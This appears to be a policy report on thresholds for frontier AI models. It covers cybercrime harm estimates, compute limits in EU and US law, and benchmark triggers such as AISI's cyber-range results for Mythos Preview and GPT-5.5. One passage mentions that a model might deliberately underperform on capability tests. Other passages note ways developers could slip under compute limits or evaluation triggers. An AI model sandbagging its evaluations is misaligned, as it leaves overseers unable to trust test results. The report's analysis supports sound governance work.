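Anterola and colleagues put numbers into the formula for cybercrime, starting with an estimate by Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90 percent confidence interval of $100 billion to $1 trillion. That estimate draws on surveys of British businesses and individual Americans, and on worldwide spending on cybersecurity. Losses reported to the FBI in 2024 came to only $16.6 billion, which Anterola and colleagues treat as a lower bound.

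They divided the $500 billion among ten kinds of attack and estimated how much a model as capable as Anthropic's Mythos Preview, released in April 2026, would add to each. For phishing, they started with 80 million attempts a year and assumed that AI would add 20 percent, or 16 million. If 12 percent of those succeeded and each cost $10,000, the added harm would be $19.2 billion. The increases across all ten kinds of attack totaled $67.9 billion a year if anyone could use the model through a public interface.

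They then multiply the harm by a factor for each release condition. The factor is 2 for published weights, because users can copy the model and strip out its safeguards. Under "trusted" access, where the developer checks who its customers are, the factor ranges from 0.001 for the least skilled attackers to 0.09 for states, which can pose as legitimate customers more easily.

| Release condition | Added harm per year if baseline is $100 billion | If $500 billion | If $1 trillion |
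|---|---|---|---|
| Published weights | $27.2 billion | $135.8 billion | $271.6 billion |
| Public interface | $13.6 billion | $67.9 billion | $135.8 billion |
| Public interface with safety filters | $7.9 billion | $39.3 billion | $78.7 billion |
| Trusted customers only | $0.06 billion | $0.32 billion | $0.63 billion |
| Internal use only | under $0.01 billion | under $0.01 billion | under $0.01 billion |

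The capability is the same in every row, but expected harm is more than 400 times higher with published weights than with trusted access. Anterola and colleagues use $1 billion a year as a reference point, taking the figure from a California law that applies it to a single incident. To keep expected harm below that level, the developer would have to cut attackers' effective access to about 1.5 percent of what a public interface gives them. No published evidence establishes that any company's customer checks and monitoring achieve this.

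Anterola and colleagues warn that nearly all of these inputs are their own assumptions. They chose the values for the ten kinds of attack to total $500 billion, and they have no measurements to support the release factors. The table's columns reflect only uncertainty about the baseline. For intrusions into large companies, they take a success rate of 0.60 from a test on a simulated network, but multiplying their estimates for the separate stages gives 0.084. Using the lower figure would cut that part of the added harm from $18 billion to about $2.5 billion.

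Some of the calculation's other choices raise the total, and others lower it. The $500 billion includes spending on defence, but the calculation attributes all of it to successful attacks. The calculation also leaves out any help that AI gives defenders. If defensive AI prevented three-quarters of the added harm from the simpler kinds of attack, the public-interface total would fall to $30.7 billion. On the other hand, the calculation counts only extra attempts. If the success rate of the original 80 million phishing attempts also rose from 10 to 12 percent, that alone would add $16 billion.

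The finding that unrestricted public access exceeds $1 billion holds when each of these changes is made separately. The finding that trusted access stays below $1 billion depends on release factors that nobody has measured, so it is better treated as a target for auditors to check.

### Harm-based and capability-based wording

Companies disagree about whether a cyber threshold should mention harm. Google DeepMind's framework of September 2025 sets its threshold where a model helps enough with high-impact attacks to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale". OpenAI's framework of April 2025 bases its High threshold on what the model can do. The threshold applies when a model "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations", for instance by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or by automating the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws.

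Anterola and colleagues conclude that the two thresholds describe roughly the same danger, but that a model could cross OpenAI's without crossing Google DeepMind's. For example, a model might be able to break into a typical company network unaided at a time when few criminals want to use it and most victims can restore their files cheaply. It would meet OpenAI's condition because it has the ability. Google DeepMind's condition also depends on N and h, so a company could reasonably argue that the added harm falls short of severe.

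OpenAI's wording is easier to test, since evaluators can check whether a model can break into a simulated network. Google DeepMind's is closer to the actual risk, but the company must also predict how attackers and victims will behave, and "severe scale" is not defined by a number. This leaves more room for judgment by a company that would rather not add safeguards. OpenAI's wording also depends partly on outside conditions, because what counts as a reasonably well-defended target will change as defences improve.

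A missing threshold can matter more than the wording of an existing one. In April 2026, OpenAI classified GPT-5.5 as High and introduced safeguards and a trusted-access programme. Anthropic's Mythos Preview did better on the same simulated network, but the company's policy had no cyber threshold, so none of its triggers applied. OpenAI also had a higher threshold, Critical, which Astra later met. When Anterola and colleagues compared the three companies in July 2026, neither of the other two had an equivalent.

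### How a capability threshold can miss harm

The case for capability thresholds depends on tests that can show a capability is absent. Barnett and Thiergart argue that tests cannot show this, because a test establishes only a minimum for what a model can do. They cite an early test in which GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5 percent of a set of buffer overflows, a common software flaw. When other researchers connected the same model to better tools, it exploited 71 percent on the first attempt and 100 percent with repeated attempts. If the threshold had been anywhere between 5 and 71 percent, the early test would have wrongly placed the model below it.

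A negative result is still evidence if the testers know how often they miss a capability that is present. Suppose one in five models of a certain type has a dangerous capability, and testers detect it in 70 percent of the models that have it. If they don't detect it in a model, the chance that the model has it anyway is 0.06/0.86, or about 7 percent. That may be low enough to release a model that could cause moderate damage, but far too high for one that could cause a catastrophe.

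For misuse, testers only need to be better than the attackers at bringing out what the model can do. They can often outdo amateurs, especially if they can retrain the model or remove its safeguards, although a thief who stole the weights could do the same. It is harder to outdo states. If the concern is a model acting on its own, testers must find abilities that the model itself might use, and it might deliberately do badly on the test. Barnett and Thiergart also doubt that warning signs will always come before the dangerous capability, since a single improvement in training or tools could produce both at once.

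Several weaker tools can together pose a danger that none poses alone. In the four-stage example, suppose four developers each release a tool that doubles the chance of success at a different stage. Each tool doubles the overall chance, so none of the four would reach a threshold set at a fivefold increase. An attacker who uses all of them has a chance of 1.0 × 1.0 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.04, which is sixteen times the original. Murray and colleagues cite interactions between capabilities as a reason to model whole attacks instead of testing each ability separately.

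The choice of baseline determines whether anyone would notice the cumulative increase. If each developer compares its tool with what attackers already have, every release looks like a doubling. Measured against a fixed starting point, the third release would show an eightfold increase. The Frontier Model Forum calls this gradual increase "risk creep". It also points out that, under a fixed baseline, a careful developer may have to hold back a model over risks that less careful competitors have already created. In mid-2025, Anthropic's initial assessments compared models with a fixed 2023 baseline, while Microsoft and Amazon compared theirs with tools already available.

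A threshold can also miss harm that comes by a route nobody thought of. For simplicity, Murray and colleagues assume that attacks by unmodelled routes have no chance of success, and their choice of scenarios favours attacks that have happened before. They justify this by arguing that new kinds of attack are probably a small part of the risk over the next 12 months. That assumption is weaker over longer periods and weakest for models that can do things no human attacker could.

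A capability threshold can miss even familiar routes to harm. Anterola and colleagues propose that stronger safeguards should begin once a model can complete the entire simulated intrusion in at least one trial, at a fixed computing budget. They calculate that a model that never completes it but is otherwise just as helpful to criminals would still add $49.9 billion in harm a year, almost entirely through phishing, fraud, simple malware and ransomware against small businesses. This estimate depends on their assumptions about the ten kinds of attack, and they defend the threshold separately, as the point where a new capability appears. If the estimate is even roughly right, most of the harm does not require completing the intrusion, and a developer would need a separate test of how much its model helps with cheap, high-volume crime.

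## Training compute

Capability tests take too much time and money to run on every model, so several laws use training compute to decide which models need closer attention. The European Union sets its threshold at 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and recent American state laws set theirs ten times higher, at 10²⁶.

### Counting the operations

A developer can count operations from the design of the model or from its use of hardware. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, give a simple formula for the first method:

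training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Tokens are the fragments of words that a language model reads. For every token, each parameter takes part in about two operations when the model makes a prediction, and about four more when the training software works out how to correct it. A model with 70 billion parameters that trains on 15 trillion tokens therefore needs

6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations

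Training compute is roughly six times the number of parameters multiplied by the number of training tokens. A model with 70 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens therefore uses about 6.3 × 10^24 floating-point operations, or 63 percent of the EU threshold of 10^25. The same model would cross the threshold at about 24 trillion tokens. For models that use only some of their parameters for each token, only the active parameters count.

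The second method multiplies the number of chips by their peak speed, the running time and the utilisation, which is the share of peak speed that the chips achieve. Nvidia's H100 chip can perform about 10¹⁵ operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic, so 2,000 of them running for 91 days at 40 percent utilisation would perform the same 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations. Utilisation is usually between 20 and 60 percent, so a poor guess can distort the total. The chip is about twice as fast in 8-bit arithmetic, so an assessor who used that speed for a 16-bit run would get 1.26 × 10²⁵ and wrongly place the model above the limit.

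Across 23 models with enough published detail, the two methods' estimates differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. Erben and colleagues recommend that developers report both estimates and that regulators use the geometric mean, which is the square root of their product. If the hardware estimate for the 70-billion-parameter model were twice the other estimate, the geometric mean would be 8.9 × 10²⁴ and the model would stay below the limit. Errors of this size are small compared with the tenfold gap between the European and American limits, but they can determine whether a model close to either limit counts as above or below it.

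### What belongs in the count

A bigger source of disagreement is which operations to include. Fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of examples, usually adds about 1 percent to the compute used in pre-training, the main training run. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) recommend leaving it out because researchers have measured the relationship between compute and performance only for pre-training, and because developers would have to recount every time someone adapted a model. But they also report that improvements made after pre-training can be worth as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute, so a count that leaves them out can miss a large gain in ability.

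The share of compute that developers spend after pre-training has also grown. For DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model trained to reason through problems, it was about 20 percent. Erben and colleagues say they probably would not have expected this a year earlier. They propose counting every operation that directly updates the final model's parameters or produces training material tailored to that model. They would not count experimental runs that the developer abandons.

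AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself, shows why the second category matters. Generating each move took about 5.4 × 10¹³ operations, while training on that move took about 10¹¹. Counting only the training step would have left out more than 99 percent of the computing.

Synthetic data, or text that one model generates to train another, can push a model over the limit. Suppose a model with 400 billion parameters writes 5 trillion of the 15 trillion tokens in the earlier example. Writing a token takes about two operations per parameter, so this adds 4 × 10²⁴ operations and brings the total to 1.03 × 10²⁵, just over the EU limit. A recital in the EU's AI Act lists synthetic data generation among the activities that count. Erben and colleagues would exclude data that other developers could reuse, because it resembles text written by people, though they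 acknowledge that the recital weighs against this.

Distillation trains a smaller model to imitate a larger "teacher". Erben and colleagues would count the operations the teacher performs during this process, but not those used to train the teacher itself. If a 400-billion-parameter teacher processed all 15 trillion tokens alongside the smaller model, it would add 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations, bringing the total to 1.83 × 10²⁵. If the teacher instead generated a reusable set of answers beforehand, those answers would be synthetic data, and the operations used to produce them might not count. A developer could therefore stay below the limit by running the teacher before training the smaller model instead of during it.

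### The limits in law

| Law or proposal | Limit in operations | Status |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | In force, with duties for general-purpose models since August 2025 |
| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ | Enacted |
| New York's RAISE Act | 10²⁶ | Enacted |
| Federal FRONTIER Act | 10²⁶ | Bill in committee in September 2026 |
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10²⁶, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences | Issued in October 2023, since revoked |

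The EU presumes that a model above its compute limit poses systemic risk. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has crossed the limit or will cross it. It must also evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and maintain cybersecurity. The provider can avoid these duties by showing that the model does not pose systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the limit as posing systemic risk.

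The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* gives the state figures and compares the state laws with an earlier draft of the federal legislation. *The FRONTIER Act*, the bill text from Rep. Trahan's office, defines a frontier model as a broadly capable model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that Jay Obernolte, one of the bill's sponsors, hopes for a committee hearing in November.

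Executive Order 14110 required companies to tell the US government about models above its compute limits and to share the results of safety tests. President Trump revoked it after taking office. California's legislature passed a bill, SB 1047, to cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost of more than $100 million, but the governor vetoed it in 2024. According to *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, the bill would have treated a fine-tuned version of a covered model as a separate model if the fine-tuning used more than 3 × 10²⁵ operations.

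### Compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler argue that compute is currently the best way to choose which general-purpose models regulators should examine. Compute is cheap to measure, available early, and hard to manipulate in one important respect. A developer can train a model to fail a test without making it less capable, but using fewer operations with the same training method generally produces a weaker model.

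Training compute also reflects a developer's resources. Heim and Koessler estimate that the final training run costs about $7 million at 10²⁵ operations and $70 million at 10²⁶, assuming an optimistic rental price for chips and excluding staff and earlier experiments. A threshold at either level exempts most universities and small firms.

They would use a compute limit mainly to trigger notification and further testing, and the test results would then determine which safeguards the developer needs. Precautions such as protecting the model's weights from theft could begin at the compute limit, provided the developer can drop them if tests show they are unnecessary. Other regulators already work in two stages. The US Environmental Protection Agency, for example, first checks whether a contaminant exceeds a set concentration and carries out a full ecological risk assessment only if it does.

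*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) defends using compute to trigger registration, where a poorly chosen threshold mainly causes unnecessary paperwork. But it calls for careful cost-benefit analysis of rules that would stop a developer from deploying a model.

The argument is weaker for biological models. Specialised biological tools generally need about a hundredth of the compute of general-purpose models, so a limit low enough to catch them would cover many developers. The tools' abilities also depend more on data quality, and researchers have not established how reliably those abilities improve with compute.

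### Hooker's and Ball's objections

Sara Hooker, who led the AI company Cohere's research lab, argued in 2024 that the relationship between compute and risk was too uncertain and changeable to support fixed limits. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) quotes her describing such limits as "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024), a Cohere policy paper based on her essay, argues that better data, new model designs and improvements after pre-training can all raise ability without a matching increase in compute. It adds that risk also depends on where people use a model and what safety work its developer has done, and that limits set above every existing model could draw regulators' attention away from harms that are already happening.

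Cohere's examples include Llama-3 8B, which outperforms Falcon 180B with less than a twentieth as many parameters. But training compute also depends on the number of training tokens. A small model trained on many more tokens can close some of the gap in operations, so the comparison may understate how much compute matters. Cohere also builds models, so it has an interest in how regulators decide whom to cover.

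Heim and Koessler accept that compute is a very crude proxy for risk. They reply that Hooker criticises compute limits for failing to determine which safeguards a model needs, although the EU and US rules mostly did not use them for that purpose. This answers the complaint that some large models are harmless, since testing can clear them. It doesn't help with dangerous small models, which fall below the limit and so go untested.

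Dean Ball, a policy writer, raised a different objection to compute thresholds in Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*. He argued that as computing gets cheaper, a fixed limit covers more developers, and regulators come under pressure to raise it. But developers also learn to do more with the same compute, so a higher limit misses small models that match earlier large ones. He noted that 18 months after GPT-4's release, models with 8 billion parameters equalled it on key benchmarks. Ball thought compute limits were acceptable for getting the largest companies to talk to the government for a few years, but not for lasting rules that impose costs.

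Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, an article from the same period, defends the limits as a way to catch dangerous abilities when they first appear. The most advanced language models had consistently been those trained with the most compute. The article argues that without a filter, regulators would have to require expensive tests of every new model, which would ruin many startups. It proposes testing all models above a limit and raising the limit if none prove dangerous. It deliberately leaves aside what to do when smaller models later gain the same abilities, which is half of Ball's dilemma.

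Transformer's plan depends on new abilities appearing first in the largest training runs. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development, has since found that GPT-5 probably used less training compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5. If regulators had tested GPT-4.5, found it safe and raised the limit to just above the compute it used, GPT-5 would not have been included in the next round of tests.

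### How quickly a fixed limit drifts

Better algorithms and training methods reduce the compute needed to reach a given level of ability. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* cites research estimating that these improvements have the same effect as doubling training compute every nine months, or multiplying it by about 2.5 each year. Erben and colleagues warn that such estimates are very uncertain because experiments at the scale of the largest models are prohibitively expensive. The table therefore includes faster assumed rates. It shows how much compute would be needed after two years to match a model trained with 10²⁵ operations, and how long it would take before 1 percent of the original compute was enough.

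| Efficiency gain per year | Gain after two years | Operations to match the original model | Time until 1 percent is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 times | 6.3 times | 1.6 × 10²⁴ | 5.0 years |
| 3 times | 9 times | 1.1 × 10²⁴ | 4.2 years |
| 6 times | 36 times | 2.8 × 10²³ | 2.6 years |
| 16 times | 256 times | 3.9 × 10²² | 1.7 years |
| 60 times | 3,600 times | 2.8 × 10²¹ | 1.1 years |

At a threefold gain per year, a model just below the EU limit would be as capable after two years as one originally trained with 9 × 10²⁵ operations. At a sixfold gain, it would match one trained with 3.6 × 10²⁶, which is above the American limits. The 70-billion-parameter model in the earlier example, at 6.3 × 10²⁴, needs a 1.6-fold gain to match the original model at the EU limit, which takes about five months at the threefold rate.

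The last column matters most for the argument that large models give early warning. At Heim and Koessler's prices, 1 percent of 10²⁵ operations costs about $70,000. If a dangerous ability first appears in a large model that regulators have tested, governments and companies can prepare defences before smaller developers catch up. They would have about four years if the yearly gain is threefold, but little more than one year if it is sixtyfold.

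These figures are based on the assumption that efficiency improves equally for every ability, but the evidence suggests that it does not. Models once needed about 34 billion parameters to score 80 percent on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics. Specialised training on synthetic data raised a 1.3-billion-parameter model's score from 45 to 68 percent, using only about 2 percent more compute. But Erben and colleagues report that small models still seem to lack the flexibility to reason across different subjects. A fast rate of improvement on one benchmark may therefore overstate how soon a small model could guide someone through a long and varied task such as making a weapon. A fast rate is more worrying if the danger depends on a single narrow skill.

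Models below the limit become more capable over time, and the number of models above it also rises. In July 2024, Heim and Koessler knew of one model available in the EU whose developer had officially reported crossing 10²⁵, and a handful of others that had probably crossed it. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gives a median forecast of 165 models above 10²⁵ and 81 above 10²⁶ by the end of 2028. Such forecasts are rough. Erben and colleagues' projections for the EU limit, covering dates up to August 2026, ranged from 25 to 2,007 models.

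### Computing at the time of use

A model can also become more capable after training if its user uses more computing power on each question, known as inference compute. The model can reason for longer, or it can produce many answers and the user can pick the best. A limit based on training compute does not include inference compute.

Suppose the 70-billion-parameter model solves a particular hacking problem once in every 1,000 attempts. A user who makes 3,000 independent attempts and can recognise a correct answer has about a 95 percent chance of getting one. If each attempt is 1,000 tokens long, all 3,000 take about 4.2 × 10¹⁷ operations, less than a ten-millionth of the training compute. A single H100 at 40 percent utilisation could do this in under 20 minutes. The training count stays at 6.3 × 10²⁴, below the EU limit.

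This approach has limits. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) notes that performance often reaches a plateau that only substantial research can overcome, so a model like GPT-4 might waste most of a 100,000-fold increase in inference compute. But the paper also reproduces results from ARC Prize, which runs an abstract puzzle test, showing performance still rising after a 10,000-fold increase. Repeated attempts also help much less when nobody can easily check the answers, as with advice on a laboratory procedure.

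OpenAI's o1 models, released in 2024, made the problem practical because OpenAI had trained them to reason at length before answering. Ball thought two of them, o1-preview and o1-mini, would probably have fallen outside SB 1047, a bill intended for the next generation of advanced models.

Regulators could try to add inference compute to the count, as Transformer suggested. But unlike training compute, inference compute differs for every user. A developer cannot know before release how much its customers will use, and if it publishes the weights, it may never know. Some versions of SB 1047 took another approach and also covered models with abilities similar to those of models above the limit. Transformer called this "a bit of a fudge". It would cover more of the relevant models, but someone would have to assess a model's abilities to know whether the law required an assessment.

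### Training across several sites

Ball also expected decentralised training, in which a developer spreads one training run across several data centres, to weaken compute limits. A run of 10²⁶ operations divided equally among four sites still totals 10²⁶, so the developer still has to report it. But splitting the run causes a problem for rules that require each data centre to identify customers who use enough computing to train a covered model. Each site would perform only 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations, so none would report the customer.

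The technique is hard because computers at every site must keep exchanging updates to the model's parameters, and the time signals take to travel between sites slows them down. Ball was unsure how far developers could take it and thought training on millions of personal devices was unlikely. He still expected progress, because most large companies would have ordinary reasons to pool their data centres. He worried less about leading companies hiding their training runs than about some other actor doing so.

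Transformer replied that a company willing to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a model would be very unlikely to lie to the government about it. This argument is persuasive when applied to a company that wants to sell its model openly, but less so for a state or for an organisation that plans to use the model in secret.

### Updating the limit

Regulators can revise a limit sensibly only if they know what it is for. Suppose the limit starts at 10²⁵ operations, efficiency improves threefold a year and the largest training runs grow fourfold a year. After two years, a regulator would have to lower the limit to 1.1 × 10²⁴ to keep covering models as capable as those originally trained with 10²⁵ operations, or raise it to 1.6 × 10²⁶ to keep covering only models near the leading edge. These two limits differ by a factor of 144, and leaving the limit unchanged would achieve neither aim.

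Erben and colleagues, including Heim, choose the second aim. They recommend that the EU raise its limit to 10²⁶ and use it to identify the 10 to 20 most advanced models. They think a falling limit would overwhelm regulators and that other rules should deal with abilities that spread to smaller models. In an earlier paper, Heim and Koessler left open whether a limit should rise or fall. They noted that it might need to rise if regulators learned that the models above it were harmless, or if society became better at defending itself.

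A limit could also move automatically, for instance by staying at a tenth of the largest known training run. This would avoid waiting for officials to act, but it would make planning harder for developers, and a leading company could shift the limit for its competitors by revealing or concealing a large run. Such a limit also follows compute alone. It would not have fallen when OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5.

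Erben and colleagues prefer continuous assessment by a permanent expert body, with formal reviews twice a year. The compute used in the largest training runs grows four- to fivefold a year, or roughly doubles every six months, so a limit aimed at those runs would need to allow for that growth between reviews. Developers also need warning before the limit changes, because a training run typically takes two to six months and a change partway through could impose duties they had not planned for.

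Existing laws and bills give officials different powers to change the compute limit. The European Commission can amend the EU limit through secondary legislation. Under the FRONTIER Act, a new Under Secretary of Commerce could raise the limit by rule, according to *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), a summary from Rep. Trahan's office. The summary mentions no power to lower it, so the bill appears better suited to following the largest models than to covering models trained with less compute. Another federal proposal, described in Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, would let the Secretary of Energy propose a new definition, which would take effect only if Congress approved it by joint resolution.

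The consequences of a late update depend on whether the limit should have risen or fallen. If the EU should have raised its limit to 10²⁶ but had not done so by the end of 2028, the median forecasts imply that the limit would cover 84 more models than necessary. If each notification cost $100,000, an invented figure, the extra notifications would waste $8.4 million. If each model also needed $5 million of testing, that would waste another $420 million.

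If a compute threshold stays the same when it should fall, dangerous models can reach the public untested. Lowering it later would also bring old, harmless models under the rules, unless the law set a cutoff date. It would not help with a dangerous model whose weights were already public, because nobody could recall the copies.

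## Benchmark scores

Testers get a benchmark score by running a finished model on a fixed set of tasks. The score reflects the training data, the methods and the late improvements, all of which a count of operations leaves out. Murray and colleagues preferred benchmarks to uplift trials and to expert attempts to draw out harmful behaviour, because those take far more work and their results apply only to the model tested, which a newer one soon replaces. They considered incident reports too scarce to use. But a benchmark score also depends on how the testers run the test, so two teams can report very different scores for the same benchmark.

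### From a set of tasks to a trigger

CyberGym is a benchmark of 1,507 tasks in which a model must demonstrate a known flaw in real software. Anterola and colleagues cite a top success rate of about 20 percent on the full set. They also cite OpenAI's figure of 81.8 percent for GPT-5.5, measured on a subset of the tasks with OpenAI's own testing software. A better model probably explains some of the gap, but the two figures don't show how much because the tasks and software also changed. Whether a trigger set at "50 percent on CyberGym" is met would depend on which figure is used.

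A usable rule therefore has to specify the tools, the computing budget, the number of attempts and the grader, as well as the tasks and the cut-off. For example, tools alone raised GPT-4 Turbo's score on buffer overflows from 5 to 71 percent.

Testers usually state the computing budget in tokens. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, limits each of its short hacking tasks to 2.5 million tokens so that it can compare models over time. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* says this limit understates what the newest models can do. AISI allows up to 100 million tokens on its simulated networks, and Anterola and colleagues report that raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million improved results by up to 59 percent.

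A benchmark score also depends on how many attempts testers allow. A model that solves a task one time in five scores 20 percent if testers count single attempts, but its expected score is 89 percent if they allow ten independent attempts and count any success. The ten-attempt score better reflects the risk when an attacker can keep trying unnoticed, while the single-attempt score is better when a failed attempt alerts the victim.

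A grader then has to decide what counts as success. This is easy in a capture-the-flag task, where the model must break into a system and retrieve a hidden string of text. It is harder for written advice, which testers often give to another AI model to grade. Murray and colleagues exclude benchmarks graded this way, because replacing the grading model would make old and new scores impossible to compare.

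In Murray and colleagues' method, specialists estimate the risk for about five tasks ranked by difficulty, and a regulator can set the trigger at the task where the estimated risk becomes too high. A model counts as able to do a task if it succeeds more than 90% of the time. The procedure assumes that a model that solves a hard task will also solve the easier ones. Cybench's capture-the-flag tasks are ranked by how long people took to solve them, but AISI has found that models struggle with some tasks people do quickly and easily complete others that people find hard.

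### Three criteria for a good indicator

Murray and colleagues require a benchmark to be unsaturated (the best models still score well below the maximum), accepted by researchers, and relevant to a step in the risk model. They judge acceptance partly by citations and use on leading scoreboards, and have specialists check relevance separately. Anterola and colleagues applied these criteria in July 2026 but interpreted acceptance more strictly, requiring independent replication.

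| Indicator | Unsaturated | Validated by others | Relevant to risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench | No, the best score is about 93 percent | Yes, by several companies | Partly, since the tasks don't form a complete attack |
| Virology Capabilities Test | Yes, the best score is about 52 percent | Yes, OpenAI and Anthropic both use it | Partly, since it covers practical laboratory knowledge but not a whole attack |
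| AISI's 32-step network range | Yes, the best average was 22 steps | Partly, since no outside team had repeated the results | Highly, since the model must carry out a whole intrusion |

They rejected Cybench because it could no longer separate the best models. Models can still improve a lot on the Virology Capabilities Test, which the biosecurity group SecureBio helped create, but higher scores on it are of little use for setting a trigger. Human experts average about 22 percent. OpenAI's GPT-4o, an August 2024 model in Anterola and colleagues' comparison, scored about 30 percent, and GPT-5.5 scored about 52 percent. A trigger set at expert level would have fired for every model in that range, and nobody has shown how much more dangerous a model would be if it scored 60 or 70 percent. Anterola and colleagues therefore treat expert-level performance as a precondition for concern, one that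 models have already met.

So a test can be unsaturated and still measure nothing at the level where a decision is needed. Murray and colleagues would also have a reservation about the virology test, because they avoid benchmarks made up of many small questions. With such a benchmark, specialists would have to combine dozens of answers to estimate a single step of an attack.

### The 32-step network range

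A cyber range is a simulated computer network that testers build for practice attacks. AISI first adapted public capture-the-flag tasks, but these were too simple and unrealistic for advanced models and poorly represented the monitoring that defenders use, according to Ghanem's *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (2025). AISI therefore built its own networks. The best known, "The Last Ones", has about 20 machines in four connected sections. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete the network's 32 steps, from first exploring it to controlling all of it.

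The model starts with access to the network, so the range doesn't test whether it could get in. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* also points out that nobody defends the network and that the model faces no penalty for actions that would set off an alarm. Completing the full range shows that a model can take over a small, weakly defended network, which is a smaller threat than the ones most companies' security staff would fear.

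| Model | Average steps out of 32 | Full completions | Runs at the full 100 million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.7 | 0 of 10 | none, stopped at 10 million |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 11 | 0 of 15 | 5 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | about 11 | 0 of 10 | 5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 | 0 of 10 | 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 22 | 2 or 3 of 10 | 10 |
| Mythos Preview, April version | 22 | 3 of 10 | 10 |
| Mythos Preview, later version | not given | 6 of 10 | 10 |

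The two counts for Mythos Preview come from different versions of the model. AISI reported three completions in April 2026, then received a newer checkpoint (a copy saved later in training) that completed the range six times. The newer version also solved a second range, an industrial control system called "Cooling Tower", in three of ten attempts, whereas the earlier one had got stuck in that range's ordinary office systems. Both versions had the same name, so a trigger that requires a test only when a company announces a new model could miss a change this large.

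The discrepancy for GPT-5.5 is harder to explain. Anterola and colleagues report two completions, a figure they take from OpenAI's report on the model, while AISI reported three in May without commenting on the difference. A chart caption in The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* labels the model GPT-5.5-Cyber, so the third completion may be due to a specialised version, but AISI calls it GPT-5.5 in its text.

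With ten runs per model, small differences mean little. If GPT-5.5 and the later Mythos Preview were equally capable and eight of their twenty runs succeeded, chance alone would split the successes at least as unevenly as six to two about one time in six. Average steps are less sensitive to a single lucky run, but they are further from the event that matters, and GPT-5.5 and the April version of Mythos Preview have the same average. AISI also notes that it cannot tell from the step count whether a model stalled because it lacked the hacking skill for the next step or because it lost track of a long task.

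### A trigger on any full completion

Anterola and colleagues' trigger is any full completion of the range at 100 million tokens, with fixed testing software and a preset number of trials. They chose it partly because no model released before 2026 had completed the range, and partly because a threshold between no completions and some is harder to dispute than one such as 5 percent, which would need to be justified.

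To stop the result from depending on one lucky run, they add a statistical condition. The trigger fires only if the Clopper–Pearson lower bound on the completion rate is above zero. This bound is the lowest true rate that is reasonably consistent with the results. For a 95 percent interval, it is the rate at which a model would do at least this well only 2.5 percent of the time. After one success in *n* runs, the bound *p* satisfies

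1 − (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.025, so p = 1 − 0.975^(1/n)

For ten runs this gives about 0.25 percent, and the result is above zero for any other number of runs too. After no successes the bound is exactly zero. The condition is therefore the same as requiring one success, so it gives no protection against a single lucky run.

A working version would compare the lower bound with a rate above zero. If the trigger required a bound above 5 percent, a model would need at least three successes in ten runs, because two give a bound of 2.5 percent and three give 6.7 percent. The April version of Mythos Preview would have qualified, and GPT-5.5 would have qualified on AISI's count but not on OpenAI's. This rule would lose the simplicity that Anterola and colleagues wanted, because someone would have to justify the choice of 5 percent.

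The proposed rule still contains a hidden cut-off, because the chance of at least one success depends on how many times the testers try.

| True completion rate | Chance that the trigger fires in 10 runs | In 50 runs | In 100 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | 10 percent | 39 percent | 63 percent |
| 5 percent | 40 percent | 92 percent | 99 percent |
| 20 percent | 89 percent | over 99 percent | over 99 percent |

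Ten runs would usually miss a model that completes the task 5 percent of the time. A developer that wanted to avoid the trigger could choose a small number of runs, and fixing the number in advance would prevent this only if someone else set it.

For the same reason, a score of zero is weaker evidence than it looks. Anterola and colleagues list completion rates "below 0.05" for models that never finished, but a model that fails all ten runs could still have a true rate of up to 31 percent. For Claude Opus 4.5, which had only five runs at the full budget, the true rate could be as high as 52 percent. Testers would need 72 runs without a success to bring the upper bound below 5 percent. AISI puts a full run with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6 at roughly $85, so 72 runs would cost about $6,100, a small sum for a company deciding whether to release a leading model.

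The token budget is another hidden cut-off. Models were still making progress when they reached 100 million tokens, so a model that fails every run at that budget might succeed with a larger one. Anterola and colleagues recognise this and make the budget part of the rule. A fixed budget keeps the test repeatable, but an attacker isn't limited to it.

They also propose higher steps for models that find software flaws on their own or break into well-defended networks. These skills don't always improve together. One external analysis they cite put Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting flaws, but its lead in finding them was less clear. They would use full CyberGym results to measure how well models find and exploit flaws, separately from the network range.

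### Two releases in April 2026

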